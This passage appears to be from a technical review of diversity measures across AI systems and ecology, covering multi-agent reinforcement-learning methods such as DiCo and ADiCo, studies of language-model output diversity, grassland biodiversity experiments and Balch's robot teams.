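The number of filled cells resembles functional richness, because both measure how much of a behaviour space is occupied and neither depends on abundance. But functional richness treats the space between extremes as full. Four controllers at the corners of a ten-by-ten grid have almost the largest possible convex hull, yet they fill only 4 of the 100 cells. A fifth controller in the middle would fill another cell without enlarging the hull. The cell count is therefore more useful to an engineer who may need a controller of intermediate speed.

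Its weakness is that the result depends on how the grid is divided. The same four controllers fill 4% of a ten-by-ten grid but 16% of a five-by-five one. Controllers with speeds of 0.99 and 1.01 m/s count as different if a boundary lies at 1 m/s, as in Balch's example of the agent that crosses a line. Parker-Holder and colleagues also object that someone has to specify the measurements in advance, and they present their own method as a learned alternative.

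### Entropy over trajectories

Entropy can also measure how widely a policy's trajectory spreads, without a grid. Santos, Aydeniz and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Augmented Multi-Objective Policy Optimization in Multiagent Systems*, record the joint position of a team of simulated rovers at each of N time steps and calculate

Ĥ = (1/N) Σ ln εₙ

where εₙ is the distance from the position at step n to its fifth-nearest neighbour among the recorded positions. If the rovers spread out twice as far in every direction, Ĥ rises by ln 2, or 0.69.

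Santos and colleagues evolved populations of 75 team policies and added a multiple of Ĥ to each policy's scores. The rovers had two conflicting objectives, and with the bonus, the range of trade-offs that the policies achieved was on average 18% larger in one task and 48% larger in another. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

The bonus is described as a reward for behavioural diversity, but its formula compares a policy only with itself. Seventy-five copies of one policy that roams widely would all receive the full bonus. The bonus encourages exploration, which may lead to a varied population, but it can't measure that variety.

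### Comparing language models by their answers

Researchers comparing language models usually have access only to the models' outputs, so they compare answers or texts instead of action distributions. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 do this with ecological indices or closely related measures.

In *When is Routing Meaningful?*, Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026) applied Hierarchic Social Entropy (HSE) to 112 open models to find out whether they differ meaningfully enough for a program to route each question to one of them. They represented each model as a list of ones and zeros recording which of about 36,000 test questions it answered correctly, and defined the distance between two models as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists. HSE was 1.62, equivalent to 3.1 completely different models (2^1.62). When they selected models one at a time for diversity, the gains levelled off after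 about nine.

Huot and colleagues constructed fifteen artificial specialists, each of which answered only the questions in its own field. The group therefore had the maximum HSE for fifteen models, 3.91, which is not a realistic target.

The distance also depends on accuracy. If two models each answer a fraction a of the questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, the cosine similarity is a and the distance is 1 − a. The distance is therefore 0.5 for models that are right half the time and 0.1 for models that are right 90% of the time, so a pool of models can become less diverse on this measure just by becoming more accurate. The lists also don't distinguish two models that give the same wrong answer to a question from two that give different wrong answers.

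Even so, this is more informative than counting models. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) uses the Hill number of order 1 with each model as a species. With equal weights, the result is the number of models, so 112 near-copies would score 112.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, treat each distinct answer as a species. Their effective team size is 2 to the power of the entropy of the answers in bits, which is again the Hill number of order 1. They ran up to 30 copies of a small open model, which answered, read one another's answers and revised their own twice. The effective size levelled off near 1.2 on two sets of multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on arithmetic problems. It approached 6 on the arithmetic problems when the copies revised without seeing relevant answers from other copies, so the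 exchange reduced diversity on those problems. On one multiple-choice set, the copies already agreed almost completely before the exchange.

This measure can't exceed 4 on a question with four options. It also falls to 1 when every agent answers correctly, and it counts thirty agents as one if they all give the same answer, even when each reaches it by a different argument.

### Comparing language models by their texts

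An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarities between these lists can be used to compute the Vendi Score. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) do this for the written reasoning of groups of agents in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, and call the score K*. The agents used three small open models, and some had a persona, an instruction such as "You are a careful logician". The table shows the results for groups that voted on science questions.

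| Group | K* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, no personas | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| Same model, different personas | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Different models, no personas | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Different models and personas | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that performance rises with K*. But giving agents different personas alone raised K* three times as much as using different models did, and hardly changed accuracy. Agents with different personas may differ mainly in how they write, which changes the embeddings of their outputs even if they make the same errors. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that K* measures differences in meaning, not whether those differences help with the task.

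In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of three agents talk for 1,000 rounds without a set topic, in 15 runs with five models. The Vendi Score, divided by the number of utterances, fell by 0.020 between the early and late phases. In a separate comparison, human discussions on Reddit scored 0.313 higher than conversations between models on the same topics.

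The researchers also tried 13 ways to make the conversations more varied. Only one, which trained the models to produce diverse output, significantly increased the distance between separate runs. But the transcripts showed that each run had degenerated into its own repetitive nonsense, the failure that Friedman and Dieng warned about.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare because their absolute values depend on the embedding model, as *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) points out. A second measure on the same embeddings does not provide independent confirmation, as *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes about the Vendi Score and the mean distance. Comparisons within one study are safer. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) calculated Vendi Scores for 26,040 pieces of written reasoning from three model families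 and found that base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, generally gave the most varied responses.

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, the study closest to ecological practice, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics and split the responses into 70 million factual claims. Their final measure of diversity is the Hill number of order 1, which they calculated without embeddings by treating two claims as the same "species" if each implies the other. A small sample contains most of the claims that a repetitive model makes, while a varied model keeps producing new ones. The researchers therefore used a form of rarefaction that reduces the samples to the same estimated completeness instead of the same size.

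Diversity rose over time in most model families, but no model was as diverse as the top 40 web pages for each topic. The pages averaged 3,110 effective claims, while GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, and giving models search results to draw on increased their diversity.

Sorting claims into species brings back the problem of drawing boundaries. Two claims that partly overlap count as entirely different. In a check of the sorting, about 14% of the claims left out of a group should have been in it, and such splits inflate the species count. A false claim also adds as much diversity as a true one.

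## Holding a team's diversity at a chosen level during training

Ecologists mostly observe a community's diversity, but engineers can also set the diversity of a team of agents during training. With earlier methods, they could only share parameters between agents, which fixed diversity at zero, or train separate networks, which left diversity to emerge by itself. *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024) introduced Diversity Control (DiCo), which holds a team's System Neural Diversity (SND) at a value the engineer chooses. SND is the mean behavioural distance over all pairs of agents.

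### Rescaling the differences between agents

In DiCo, all agents share one network, and each agent also has a network of its own that outputs a deviation from the shared policy. The method measures the SND of the deviations and multiplies them all by the same factor:

policy of agent i = shared part + (target SND / measured SND) × deviation of agent i

Suppose three robots receive the same observation and the shared network outputs a speed of 0.5 m/s. The robots' own networks add deviations of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.3 m/s. The distances between pairs are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, so the measured SND, which is their mean, is 0.267. If the target is 0.8, the scaling factor is 0.8/0.267 = 3. Multiplying each deviation by 3 changes the robots' speeds to 0.8, 0.2 and 1.4 m/s. The distances become 0.6, 0.6 and 1.2, and their mean is 0.8.

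This works because subtracting one policy from another cancels the shared part, and tripling every deviation triples every distance. With a target of 0, the deviations become zero and the team is homogeneous.

Hierarchic Social Entropy could replace SND, since it also doubles when every distance doubles. A Hill number would not work, because it counts four distinct policies as four types however close they are. The determinant of the table of distances also appears unsuitable, although Bettini and colleagues list it as suitable. For n agents, multiplying every distance by c multiplies the determinant by cⁿ, so the formula would not give the target diversity.

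The measured SND is an average over all observations in a batch of training data, smoothed over successive batches. Agents can therefore differ greatly in some situations and not at all in others. In one test, two simulated agents each had their own goal. With a target SND of 0, both settled at the midpoint between the goals. With higher targets, they differed most in the area between the goals, where they had to move in opposite directions, and little where both goals were in the same direction.

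For large teams, measuring a sample of the pairs of agents is enough. *Graph-SND* kept the diversity of 50-agent teams within 1% of the target by measuring about a tenth of the pairs. The scaling factor stays fixed after training, so a team's SND may change if its observations later differ from those in training.

### Steering the rowing boat

The rowing boat from the earlier comparison of measures is a rare task whose best SND can be calculated. For four agents, the best value is 1.33, which they reach when the two sides always push at full strength in opposite directions. Bettini and colleagues trained six kinds of team, three times each.

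| Team | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Target of 1.33 | Highest reward |
| No target | Similar behaviour and SND, but slower to learn |
| Target of 0.5 | Lower reward |
| Target of 2 | Lower reward |
| Target of 0 | Did not solve the task |
| One shared network that observes each agent's number | Settled on a worse solution |

The researchers suspect that the last team failed because a single network struggles to switch abruptly between two opposite behaviours.

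If agents on the same side act alike, a target of 0.5 limits the average distance between the two sides to 0.75, so the agents can't always push at full strength. The forces actually applied can't meet a target of 2, because four forces between −1 and 1 have a mean pairwise distance of at most 1.33. The experiment therefore compares the right amount of diversity with far too little and with more than the force limits allow. It doesn't show how much a small error in the target would matter.

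The task also suits DiCo unusually well. The only arrangement of real pushes with a mean distance of 1.33 puts two agents at each extreme, so training only has to determine which agents to pair and which way each pair should push.

A target can help even when nobody knows the best value. In a game of tag where two agents chased a third, the chasers reached an SND of about 0.3 without a target, and both ran straight at the third agent. A target of 0.3 gave the same reward, but a target of 0.6 nearly doubled the reward, and the chasers learned to cut off escape routes. An engineer who is unsure of the best value can instead set a minimum or a maximum, so that DiCo rescales the policies only when SND is outside the allowed range.

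### Letting performance set the target

Trying several targets requires a full training run for each. Adaptive Diversity Control (ADiCo), introduced in *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, searches for a good target within a single run. It keeps a current guess and adds a small wave to it:

target = guess + a sin φ

Here a is the height of the wave, and φ advances a little each cycle. In each cycle, DiCo trains the agents at the current target, and then ADiCo measures the team's average return (total reward) over 200 test episodes.

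Suppose the return rises by 0.5 for each unit of SND near the current guess, and a is 0.1. The return is then 0.05 above average at the top of the wave and 0.05 below at the bottom. ADiCo multiplies these differences by (2/a) sin φ. This gives 20 × 0.05 × 1 = 1 at the top, 20 × (−0.05) × (−1) = 1 at the bottom, and 0 halfway between. The average over a whole wave is 0.5, which is the slope. ADiCo raises the guess if the slope is positive and lowers it if the slope is negative. Filters reduce the effect of noise and of the slow improvement from ordinary learning.

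The researchers tested ADiCo with three agents on six configurations of two tasks, running each configuration five times. In the first task, the agents had three, two or one goals between them. In the second, they carried a ball to a goal while balancing it on a platform, and the ball had one of three masses.

| Configuration | SND under ADiCo |
|---|---|
| Three goals | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Two goals | About 0.8 |
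| One goal | Near 0 |
| Balancing, all three masses | Low |

The values for the goal task are consistent with one another. With two goals, two of the three agents should behave identically, so SND should be two thirds of its value with three goals, or 0.80 to 0.87. With three goals, runs that started from targets of 0, 0.5 and 1 all ended in the same range.

ADiCo performed about as well as the best of nine fixed targets, each of which needed its own training run. But the engineer still has to choose the size and speed of the wave, the rate of adjustment and the filter settings. The value of 1.2 to 1.3 is not a precise optimum, since the best fixed target for three goals was 1.0, and a version of ADiCo that froze the target once it seemed to have settled also stopped near 1.0. The frozen version took longer to reach the goals, but the comparison can't separate the benefit of the continuing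 wave from that of further adjustments.

In the balancing task, teams with no diversity target grew more diverse as their reward fell, and their performance collapsed with the heaviest ball. The rise in diversity may have caused the collapse, but failing might also make agents behave more differently from each other. Teams with a target of 0, and teams under ADiCo, could still balance the same ball, which is stronger evidence that diversity was the cause. However, the benefit may come from learning mostly through the shared network rather than from low diversity itself.

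ADiCo follows the local slope, so it can stop at a value that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. This could happen in the game of tag, where rewards were similar at an SND of 0 and of 0.3, so a search that started at 0 might stop before reaching 0.6.

### Rewarding agents for being different

Many other methods encourage diversity with an intrinsic reward, a bonus that the training algorithm adds to the task reward. Jiang and Lu (2020), in *The Emergence of Individuality*, train a classifier to guess which agent made a given observation, and reward each agent for being recognised. The agents then keep to observations of their own, which makes the classifier more accurate and the bonus larger.

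Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, base their bonus on an agent's whole trajectory, the sequence of its observations and actions. The bonus approximates the mutual information between trajectory and identity:

I = H(trajectory) − H(trajectory, given the agent)

H is Shannon entropy. If one agent always goes left and another always goes right, I is ln 2 − 0, or 0.69. If both choose at random, I is 0. Ecologists use the same formula to separate the diversity between communities from the diversity within them. Here the agents are the communities and the trajectories are the species, so the exponential of I is a beta diversity, the effective number of distinct agents. *R3DM (2025)* instead rewards a strong link between an agent's role and its future trajectory.

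Mutual information does not depend on how different the trajectories are. Two robots that always keep to separate lanes score 0.69 whether the lanes are a metre or a kilometre apart. The bonus can therefore make agents distinguishable but can't hold them at a chosen distance.

The bonus also changes the agents' objective. Suppose a team earns 10 points if both agents go to the same goal and 9.5 if they go to different ones, and the bonus for different goals is 0.69. If the bonus has a weight of 1, different goals earn 10.19 in total, so training favours the worse solution. With a weight of 0.5, they earn only 9.85, so training favours the same goal. Bettini and colleagues object that engineers may have to retune this weight for every task. *Individual Contributions as Intrinsic Exploration Scaffolds for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning (2024)* adds that many bonuses are themselves learned,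 so the objective keeps shifting during training.

DiCo doesn't change the reward but can have a similar drawback, since any target above 0 rules out solutions in which all agents behave identically. Büchi and colleagues describe a trade-off between bonuses, which don't guarantee any particular level of diversity, and constraints, which require a target in advance. Bonuses have an advantage for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions, because DiCo's rescaling is no longer exact for them.

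Li and colleagues combine their diversity bonus with a penalty. Each agent estimates the value of its actions with a shared network and an individual one, and the penalty keeps the individual network's contribution small. In tests on simulated football and a StarCraft battle, removing either the bonus or the penalty made the teams worse. Without the penalty, the StarCraft team did about as well as one trained by a standard method with no diversity bonus. The researchers conclude that excessive diversity harms cooperation. This is plausible, but they didn't report a measure of the teams' diversity, so the individual networks may simply have been harder to train without the penalty.

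### Meeting the target without useful differences

A team can reach its SND target through differences that don't help with the task. The clearest evidence is a test in which Bettini and colleagues gave two agents the same goal, so the best SND was 0. The team's SND matched the target in every case. With low positive targets, the agents differed mainly when they were far from the goal, and both still reached it. The reward fell as the target rose, and with a target of 1 only one agent reached the goal.

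A target that is too high can also cause harm when the task needs diversity. With two goals and a target of 1.5, the agents differed by almost the same amount everywhere, even where they should have acted alike, and training became unstable.

Agents could also meet the diversity target without ever acting differently. Suppose two robots can push with a force between −1 and 1, but their networks output forces of 1 and 5. SND measures a distance of 4, although both robots push with a force of 1. The networks could meet a target of 2 by doing this in half of all situations and outputting identical forces in the rest. Bettini and colleagues discourage this with a penalty on outputs outside the allowed range. They describe the problem as a possibility and don't report how often it happens. The penalty is also an extra training objective, which DiCo was meant to avoid.

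Büchi and colleagues point out that even real differences in action may not change the outcome if a robot can produce the same movement in several ways. Their experiments used a variant of DiCo that controls the diversity of behaviours without tying each one to an agent. Success rates stayed stable across diversity targets that spanned roughly two orders of magnitude. They take this as evidence that the constraint doesn't interfere with the reward. It also suggests that much of the diversity at the higher targets was unnecessary, so a high diversity value is weak evidence that the agents have useful roles.

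### One target for the whole team

Teams that divide roles very differently can have the same SND, so a target SND doesn't specify which agents should differ. The reward has to determine which division of roles the team learns.

With a diversity target of 1.33, the boat's agents sorted themselves into the correct pairs. In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) trained teams of five physically identical players in simulated football. One player became a goalkeeper without anyone assigning the role, and the table of distances showed its policy was far from all the others.

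A single target could still cause conflicts. If two of three agents need to become more alike, their convergence lowers SND, and DiCo then enlarges every difference in the team, including those that were already right. This argument rests on the formula rather than on an experiment. The ADiCo paper acknowledges that different agents or roles may need different levels of diversity, and it suggests adjusting several targets at once as future work.

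DiCo also ties each deviation to one agent, which is a problem if agents have to exchange roles. Büchi and colleagues designed a task in which one agent holds down a plate to keep a door open, then goes through once a teammate has reached a second plate on the other side. DiCo failed even with the best diversity target found by a search. Their own method succeeded by reassigning behaviours after events such as a door opening. DiCo's failure may have more to do with memory than with diversity, because a single observation doesn't reveal which stage the task has reached.

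## How diversity affects performance

Engineers can set a team's diversity, but they need to know whether a diverse team will perform better. Ecologists have studied a similar question by planting plots with different numbers of species and weighing what grows.

### Grassland experiments

One of the best-known diversity experiments began in 1994 at Cedar Creek in Minnesota. Researchers cleared an abandoned farm field and seeded each plot with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 species. They drew the species at random from a pool of 18 and planted about 30 plots with each number of species, according to *Using Phylogenetic, Functional and Trait Diversity*. *Seasonal shifts from plant diversity to consumer control of grassland productivity* reports a total of 168 plots of 9 by 9 metres, which the researchers weed to keep out other species.

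The effect of diversity grew during the first seven years. *Diversity and Productivity in a Long-Term Grassland Experiment* (Tilman, Reich and colleagues, 2001) reports that by then, plots with 16 species had 2.7 times as much biomass as plots with one.

The result also holds outside Minnesota. *Linking biodiversity and ecosystems* compares Cedar Creek with BIODEPTH, an experiment at eight European sites with different climates and soils. Across those sites, biomass rose with the logarithm of the number of species, so each doubling added about the same amount of biomass, whether from one species to two or from eight to sixteen.

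The Jena Experiment in Germany has measured hundreds of plots of grasses, herbs and legumes since 2002. In *Linking plant diversity–productivity relationships to plant functional traits of dominant species*, Dietrich, Eisenhauer and Roscher (2023) studied plots there with 1, 2, 6 and 9 species after fifteen years. They take as established that diverse plots produce more because species with different traits use resources in complementary ways, and investigate whether slow changes in the soil add to this effect.

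Some ecologists doubt that these experiments say much about natural grasslands, where species don't come and go at random.

### Complementarity and selection

Drawing species at random also makes the results harder to interpret. With a pool of 18 species, a 16-species plot has an 89% chance of containing the most productive one, while a single-species plot has a 6% chance. Diverse plots could therefore produce more just because they are more likely to contain a very productive species that comes to dominate.

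In 2001, the ecologists Michel Loreau and Andy Hector published a way to separate this effect from the benefits of living together. Suppose two species yield 100 and 50 when grown alone. If half the seed in a plot comes from each, and neither affects the other, they should yield 50 and 25.

| | Species 1 | Species 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield when grown alone | 100 | 50 | |
| Expected yield in the mixture | 50 | 25 | 75 |
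| Actual yield in the mixture | 70 | 25 | 95 |
| Actual yield as a fraction of yield alone | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Difference from the expected fraction of 0.5 | +0.2 | 0 | |

The mixture yields 20 more than expected. With N for the number of species, M for a species' yield alone and Δ for the difference in the last row, the gain is

N × mean(Δ) × mean(M) + N × covariance(Δ, M)

The first term is the complementarity effect. Here it is 2 × 0.1 × 75, or 15. It is positive when species do better on average in the mixture than they would alone.

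The second term is the selection effect. The covariance is the average of (0.2 − 0.1) × (100 − 75) and (0 − 0.1) × (50 − 75), which is 2.5. Multiplying it by the number of species, two, gives a selection effect of 5. The effect is positive when the species that are most productive alone benefit most from being in the mixture.

If the two species had instead yielded 80 and 10, the differences would have been +0.3 and −0.3. Complementarity would have been 0 and selection would have accounted for the whole gain of 15, because the first species would only have taken space from the second.

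Even the original mixture yields 95, which is 20 more than the average of the two monocultures but less than the 100 that the first species yields alone. A farmer who only wanted hay would therefore plant the first species. A mixture can't yield more than the best monoculture through selection alone, because when the fractions in the table add up to 1, the mixture's yield is a weighted average of the monoculture yields and can't exceed the largest of them.

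*Strong positively diversity–productivity relationships in the natural sub-alpine meadow communities* cites evidence that complementarity is the main cause of the gains from diversity, but that mixtures were rarely more productive than the best single species. At Cedar Creek, however, Tilman and colleagues found that many of the more diverse plots outperformed the best monoculture, which rules out selection as the only cause of the gains. Time may explain the difference, since the gains at Cedar Creek kept growing.

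The calculation of complementarity doesn't identify why plants grow better in a mixture. The species may divide up water, light and nutrients, as the name suggests, but the result would be the same if they grew better for some other reason. *Plant-soil feedbacks help explain biodiversity-productivity relationships* tests one such reason, the effect of plants on the soil. The researchers grew each of 16 species in soil that each of the 16 had previously occupied, then used the growth rates to simulate 63 mixtures and compared the results with real plots. As the title indicates, these soil effects account for part of the advantage of a mixture.

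### Traits or species counts

If plants benefit from being different from one another, an index based on traits should predict productivity better than the number of species does. This is hard to test in the field because the two measures tend to rise together. At Cedar Creek, for example, the number of species rose along with Petchey and Gaston's FD, which is the branch length of a trait-based tree.

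*Using a Multi-Trait Approach to Manipulate Plant Functional Diversity* reports a greenhouse experiment that varied functional diversity while keeping the number of species constant. Functional diversity explained 32% of the variation in biomass, compared with 14% at Cedar Creek, 15% at Jena and 13% in California in earlier field experiments.

The experiment is good evidence that trait differences matter even when the number of species stays the same, but weaker evidence that FD is the better predictor, because a number that doesn't vary can't predict anything. The percentage may also be higher because a greenhouse removes many other causes of variation. Keeping the number of species constant doesn't fully exclude selection, because mixtures with high FD might be more likely to contain one particularly productive kind of plant, such as a legume.

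*Both mass ratio effects and community diversity drive biomass production* calls earlier results on functional diversity and evenness inconclusive. It tests the mass ratio hypothesis, which holds that productivity depends mainly on the traits of the most abundant species. The experiment found support for both this hypothesis and an effect of diversity. To predict a meadow's yield, an ecologist therefore needs to know the traits of the dominant plants and how much the plants differ.

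### Soccer and foraging robots

Diversity improves performance in some robot teams and reduces it in others. Balch used reinforcement learning to train teams of four simulated soccer players against a fixed opponent. Each player could detect only whether it was behind the ball, and chose between moving to the ball, getting behind it and moving to the back of the field. With a shared reward, all four players received a positive reward when their team scored and a negative one when the opponent did. With individual rewards, a player received a positive reward when it scored a goal itself and a negative one if it was nearest the ball when the opponent scored.

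| | Shared reward | Individual rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Policies after training | One forward, one or two goalies, one or two players who always try to get behind the ball | Four forwards |
| Simple social entropy (bits) | 1.5 | 0 |
| Average result of a 10-point game | Won 6–4 | Lost 4–6 |
| Average margin | +2 | −2 |

With individual rewards, a goalie would have lost points when the opponent scored and never gained any, so no robot learned to defend.

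The opponent had three forwards and a goalie. The individually rewarded robots all learned the same policy as its forwards, so their team differed from the opponent only in having a fourth forward instead of a goalie. On average they lost, which suggests that the goalie was valuable. However, the averages include early games, when the robots had barely begun to learn.

In Balch's foraging experiments, less diverse teams did better. Teams of one to eight simulated robots had ten minutes to collect red and blue objects and deliver them to the matching bins. Balch compared a shared reward, individual rewards and "shaped" rewards, which a robot also receives for intermediate steps such as picking up an object. Diversity, measured by Hierarchic Social Entropy, had a rank correlation of −0.96 with performance. Teams with a shared reward were the most diverse and performed worst. Teams with individual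 or shaped rewards performed about as well as the best hand-written strategy, in which every robot followed the same policy.

Balch believes the explanation is that soccer is unavoidably a team activity, while a single robot can forage alone. Tests on real robots fit this explanation. After training, one robot delivered an average of 8.4 objects and two delivered 14.6, so adding a second robot increased deliveries by about three quarters without any division of roles.

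Neither experiment shows that diversity caused the difference in performance, because Balch varied the reward and diversity changed as a result. The foraging robots started with random policies, which made the teams as diverse as possible before training. A shared reward rewarded each robot whenever a teammate delivered something, regardless of what the robot itself was doing, so the robot got less guidance about which of its own actions helped. The high diversity of the teams with a shared reward may therefore have been partly left over from their random start.

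Teams with hand-written policies avoid this problem. *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging* describes two earlier studies of such teams. In one, Balch compared two heterogeneous strategies with a homogeneous one and again found that performance fell as diversity rose. In the other, Goldberg and Matarić tried to stop robots from getting in each other's way, either by ranking them or by letting only one robot make the final deliveries, but teams without these special roles performed best.

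### When specialists earn more

Balch's explanation is about whole tasks, but the benefit of diversity also depends on how a task turns effort into reward. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, study teams whose agents each have one unit of effort to divide among several tasks. An inner aggregator combines the agents' efforts on each task into a score, and an outer aggregator combines the scores into the team's reward:

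reward = U(T(efforts on task 1), T(efforts on task 2), …)

where T is the inner aggregator and U the outer one. The heterogeneity gain is the best reward the team can earn when agents may divide their effort differently, minus the best it can earn when all must divide it in the same way. It corresponds to comparing a mixture with the best monoculture instead of the average one.

Suppose two robots have to search two rooms. One thorough searcher per room is enough, so a room's score is the larger of the two robots' efforts there. Both rooms must be searched well, so the reward is the lower of the two scores. If each robot takes a different room, both scores are 1 and the reward is 1. If both robots must divide their effort in the same way, the best they can do is spend half on each room, which makes both scores and the reward 0.5. The heterogeneity gain is the difference between the two rewards,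 0.5.

The table shows the gain for two agents and two tasks with other combinations.

| Combining scores across tasks | Minimum within tasks | Mean within tasks | Maximum within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a task's score is the lowest effort any agent puts into it, every agent has to contribute equally and specialists are useless. If the team's reward is its highest score on any task, it needs to do only one task well, so all the agents can work on that one.

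Amir and colleagues generalise this using Schur-convexity. A function is Schur-convex if dividing the same total less equally never lowers its value, and Schur-concave if doing so never raises it. The sum of squares is Schur-convex. For example, efforts of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5, while efforts of 1 and 0 give 1. The sum of square roots is Schur-concave, and the same efforts give 1.41 and 1. A plain sum is both, because it depends only on the total.

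Their first theorem assumes that the inner aggregator is strictly Schur-convex, meaning that dividing the same total effort less equally among agents always raises a task's score. It also assumes that the reward rises whenever any task's score rises. Under these conditions, the heterogeneity gain is positive unless every best homogeneous plan puts all the effort into a single task. For example, if two agents each split their effort equally between two tasks, both scores rise when each agent instead specializes in a different task, because the total effort on each task stays the same but is less equally divided.

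By the second theorem, the gain is zero if the inner aggregator is Schur-concave, because any plan can be changed to split the effort on each task equally among the agents without lowering the score. This covers a version of the military game Colonel Blotto in which several colonels send troops to the same battlefields against a fixed opponent. The result of each battle depends only on the total number of troops sent, so two colonels sending half an army each do as well as one sending a whole army. If troops from different colonels fought badly together, the first theorem could apply instead, and specialised colonels would do better.

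According to a third theorem, the gain is zero if the outer aggregator is strictly Schur-convex, the task scores always add up to the same total, and a task without any effort scores zero. The best plan is then to put all effort into one task, which a homogeneous team can do.

The gain need not be all or nothing. Amir and colleagues also consider a weighted average that gives larger efforts more weight, with a number t that sets how much more. For two agents and two tasks, when the outer aggregator is a plain mean or favours equal scores, the gain is at least

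eᵗ/(eᵗ + 1) − 1/2

This is 0.23 when t is 1 and 0.49 when t is 5, and it approaches the 0.5 of the room search as t grows. An engineer can therefore make specialisation more or less valuable by adjusting the reward.

### What happens when agents have to learn

The theorems compare the best possible plans, but a team may not find those plans. Amir and colleagues therefore trained teams whose agents each had their own network and teams whose agents shared one. They subtracted the reward of the teams with shared networks from that of the teams with separate networks.

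In a one-step game with four agents and four tasks, the theory predicts a gain of 0.75 when the score within each task is the maximum and the reward is the minimum or mean of the scores. The measured gains were 0.69 and 0.72. When agents had to put all their effort into one task, the measured gains matched the predictions exactly.

The theoretical gain from diversity can't be negative, because agents that are free to differ can also act alike, but the gain measured in training sometimes was. In one game with eight agents and eight tasks, which gave a reward of 1 only if all the agents chose the same task, agents with separate networks received 0.75 less on average than agents sharing one network. The agents with separate networks had to learn to choose the same task, whereas those sharing a network did so from the start. According to Amir and colleagues, longer training moves such negative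 gains towards zero.

They also tested moving agents. In one experiment, two agents had to reach two goals, and an agent's effort towards each goal depended on how close it was. The reward took the maximum effort within each task (here, each goal) and the minimum across tasks. Agents that shared a network both headed for the midpoint between the goals, while agents with separate networks took one goal each, and the gain from separate networks was 0.21. In a game of tag with two chasers and two escapees, the same reward rule gave the largest gain, 3.47. Taking the mean across tasks instead gave a gain of only 0.36, with a standard deviation of 1.44 between runs, so that result only weakly supports the theory.

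In simulated football, only part of the reward had the form the theorems require. The gain was still clearly positive for the two rules that should favour specialists (1.76 and 1.18) and close to zero for the two that should not. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single drill in which two agents had to handle the ball and one opponent.

The researchers also tested the theory with a search algorithm that adjusted the reward rule in the two-goal task to widen the gap between separate and shared networks. The algorithm started from plain averages and moved towards Schur-convex aggregators within tasks and Schur-concave ones across them, as the theory predicts. It searched only families of functions that the researchers chose for their variable curvature, so it could confirm the theory but was unlikely to reveal other reasons for diversity.

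The most important experiment for engineers gave agents in the two-goal task a sensor for detecting each other. The gain from diversity shrank as the sensor's range increased, and eventually disappeared, because agents with the same network could detect each other and go to different goals. The theorems therefore indicate when agents need to act differently, not when they need different policies, because agents that share a network can fill different roles if their observations distinguish them.

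The distinction between policies and efforts helps to reconcile the theory with Balch's foraging results. Amir and colleagues analyse a foraging game in which a single agent can collect any item. They find a positive heterogeneity gain, because agents with identical efforts would all go to the same item. Balch's homogeneous robots had identical policies, but each went after objects that it could see, so their efforts differed and the team spread out.

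### Does maximum heterogeneity maximise productivity?

*The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* (Artis, Akarca and Achterberg, 2026) argues that any group of agents that optimises its joint performance becomes increasingly heterogeneous, up to a limit set by the environment. The claim covers species, neurons, firms and computer chips.

Their evidence comes from a simulation in which all kinds of work lie on a circle. A demand curve shows how much of each kind is needed. Each agent has a bell-shaped skill curve of fixed area, narrow for a specialist and wide for a generalist. In the simplest case, the team's output is the sum of these skill curves. An algorithm adjusts the skill curves' positions and widths to reduce unmet demand. Heterogeneity is measured as 1 less than the similarity-sensitive diversity of order 2, so a team of identical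 agents scores 0.

As the researchers added agents, heterogeneity rose and then levelled off. Across eight demand curves, the final level of heterogeneity had a correlation of 0.90 with the variety of the demand. The curves differed only in their number of evenly spaced peaks, from one to eight, so the correlation largely shows that more separate kinds of work call for more kinds of agent.

"Maximum" is therefore a misleading word for what the simulation found. Its own results include several cases in which heterogeneity is unnecessary:

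- If demand is the same all round the circle, a team of similar generalists can meet it.
- If demand has one narrow peak, identical specialists are best.
- If resources are abundant, a homogeneous team also meets the demand, and the team's final make-up depends on where the algorithm started.
- If agents can't collaborate, each has to cover all the demand itself. Eight isolated agents facing two peaks became nearly identical generalists, with a heterogeneity of 0.18, compared with 1.46 when all eight were connected.

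The advantage of heterogeneity also depends on the shape of the skill curves. Output in this model is a sum, which is Schur-concave, so Amir and colleagues' second theorem suggests that a homogeneous team could match a heterogeneous one. For example, if two equally connected specialists each cover one of two peaks, total output stays the same when they are replaced by two identical agents whose skill curves are the average of the originals, with half the skill at each peak. The model excludes this homogeneous team because it allows each agent only one peak. Artis and colleagues chose the single peak for simplicity and acknowledge that other shapes are possible.

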